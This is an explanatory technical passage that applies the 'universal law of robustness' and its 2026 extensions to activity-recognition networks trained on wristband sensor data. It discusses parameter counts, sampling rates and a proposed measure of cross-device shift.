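Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result that involves both the length of the input and the size of the network. They measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the steepest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. For a network with $p$ parameters that closely fits $n$ noisy examples with $d$ inputs each, and ignoring constants and logarithms,

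$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The proof works by counting. Suppose the labels are randomly 1 or −1. For many kinds of data with a large $d$, a function that isn't steep gives nearly the same output for nearly every input, so it can hardly match both labels. The chance that one particular function fits all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ clearly different functions. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about

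$$e^{p}\times e^{-nd/L^2} = e^{\,p-nd/L^2}$$

This is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging gives the law.

For the HARVAR networks, increasing the window from 128 to 200 readings raises the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{200/128} = 1.25$. Increasing the parameter count from 24,864 (TinyHAR) to 297,412 (Attend and Discriminate) lowers it by a factor of about 3.5. The table shows the bound relative to TinyHAR at 64 Hz.

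| Network | 64 Hz | 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| TinyHAR | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| DeepConvLSTM | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Attend and Discriminate | 0.29 | 0.36 |

A higher sampling rate and a larger network both increase MACs, but they have opposite effects on the steepness bound here. Attend and Discriminate at 100 Hz needs 55 times as many MACs as TinyHAR at 64 Hz, yet its bound is almost three times lower. If steepness determined how far accuracy falls on a new watch, MACs would be a poor predictor of the drop.

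### Why these numbers are only illustrative

The law needs several assumptions, and wristband data may not meet them:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes a gently sloping function almost constant over the data.
- The labels contain noise, and the network fits them more closely than it could without fitting some of that noise.
- The weights aren't extremely large.
- The scale of the inputs keeps a whole window at a length of about 1, however many readings it has.

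The second assumption is doubtful for HARVAR because Khaked and colleagues stopped training early. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping before a network fits the noise could avoid the law's conclusion. The last assumption determines which changes count as equally large. With this scaling, a change of $e$ in every reading has the same length in a short window as in a long one. If the change instead has a fixed total length in the original units, the factor $d$ cancels.

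The factor $d$ also depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any distribution of inputs within a bounded space and proves a bound of $\sqrt{n/p}$, which still depends on network size but no longer on the sampling rate. It even suggests adding extra inputs to make a network more robust when a dataset is extremely large for its number of dimensions.

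Even under isoperimetry, $d$ may be the data's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary, rather than the number of readings. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds in this form, and they proved it for certain smooth surfaces. A two-second movement with no frequencies above 10 Hz has about 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 independent values per axis, or 120 across three axes. Sampling it at 100 Hz instead of 64 Hz adds readings but no new variation, so the factor of 1.25 becomes 1. Noise or strap vibrations between 32 and 50 Hz would add some variation, though perhaps not much.

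Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with an earlier experiment on handwritten digits, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". Networks trained to resist attacks went from about 10% to 90% accuracy under attack at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at about 3 million. With an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law predicts that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed. This roughly matches the experiment, but the test is weak because the range for the dimension is tenfold.

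### Extensions from 2026

Recent work has removed some of these assumptions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for a common kind of two-layer network without limiting the size of the weights. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to data with more frequent extreme values, if the network doesn't have too many parameters for the number of examples. The two larger HARVAR networks, with roughly 13,500 training windows, exceed that limit. Peter's bound for such cases still grows with $\sqrt{d}$, but it falls faster as parameters are added.

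von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, adapted the law to classifiers, for which steepness can mislead. Doubling all of a classifier's scores doubles its steepness without changing a single decision. They use the average distance from an example to the nearest input that gets a different label. Under similar assumptions, they proved that a classifier which closely fits noisy data needs about $nd$ parameters to keep this distance large. In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, wider networks did keep examples further from the boundary.

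Those experiments matter because the law gives only a lower bound on steepness. A large network can be smoother than the law allows a small one to be, but training may still produce a steep one. Peter cites a proof that, by one measure of sensitivity, some models with random first-layer features stay fragile no matter how many parameters they have.

A smooth network can also do badly on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, compared a network's error on training data and on new data when an attacker may change each input by a length of up to $\rho$. If the noise in the labels has variance $\sigma^2$ and the squared error on unaltered training data is $R$, the error under attack is higher on new data by at least

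$$\sigma^2 - (\sqrt{R} + L\rho)^2$$

For example, with $\sigma^2 = 0.10$, $R = 0.01$ and $L\rho = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.06. A network that has fitted the noise can look robust on its training data even though its error on new data can't fall below the noise level. Here too, the new data come from the same source as the training data. Von Berg and colleagues likewise say that their results give no explicit bounds on error when the source changes.

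### Measuring how close a new watch comes to the worst case

The simultaneous recordings in HARVAR could help to connect this theory to natural shift. Researchers could align the two brands' recordings from the same wrist, resample them to one rate and subtract them. This would give the actual change $\delta_i$ in each reading. With the gradients of a trained network, they could then calculate

$$a = \frac{\sum_i g_i\delta_i}{\sum_i |g_i\delta_i|}$$

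If $a$ is 1, every difference between the watches raises the loss, as in a deliberate attack. If $a$ is near 0, the differences mostly cancel and the argument from input length barely applies to this shift. Researchers should also check that $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ roughly matches the actual rise in the loss, since two brands of watch may differ too much for a first-order calculation to be accurate.
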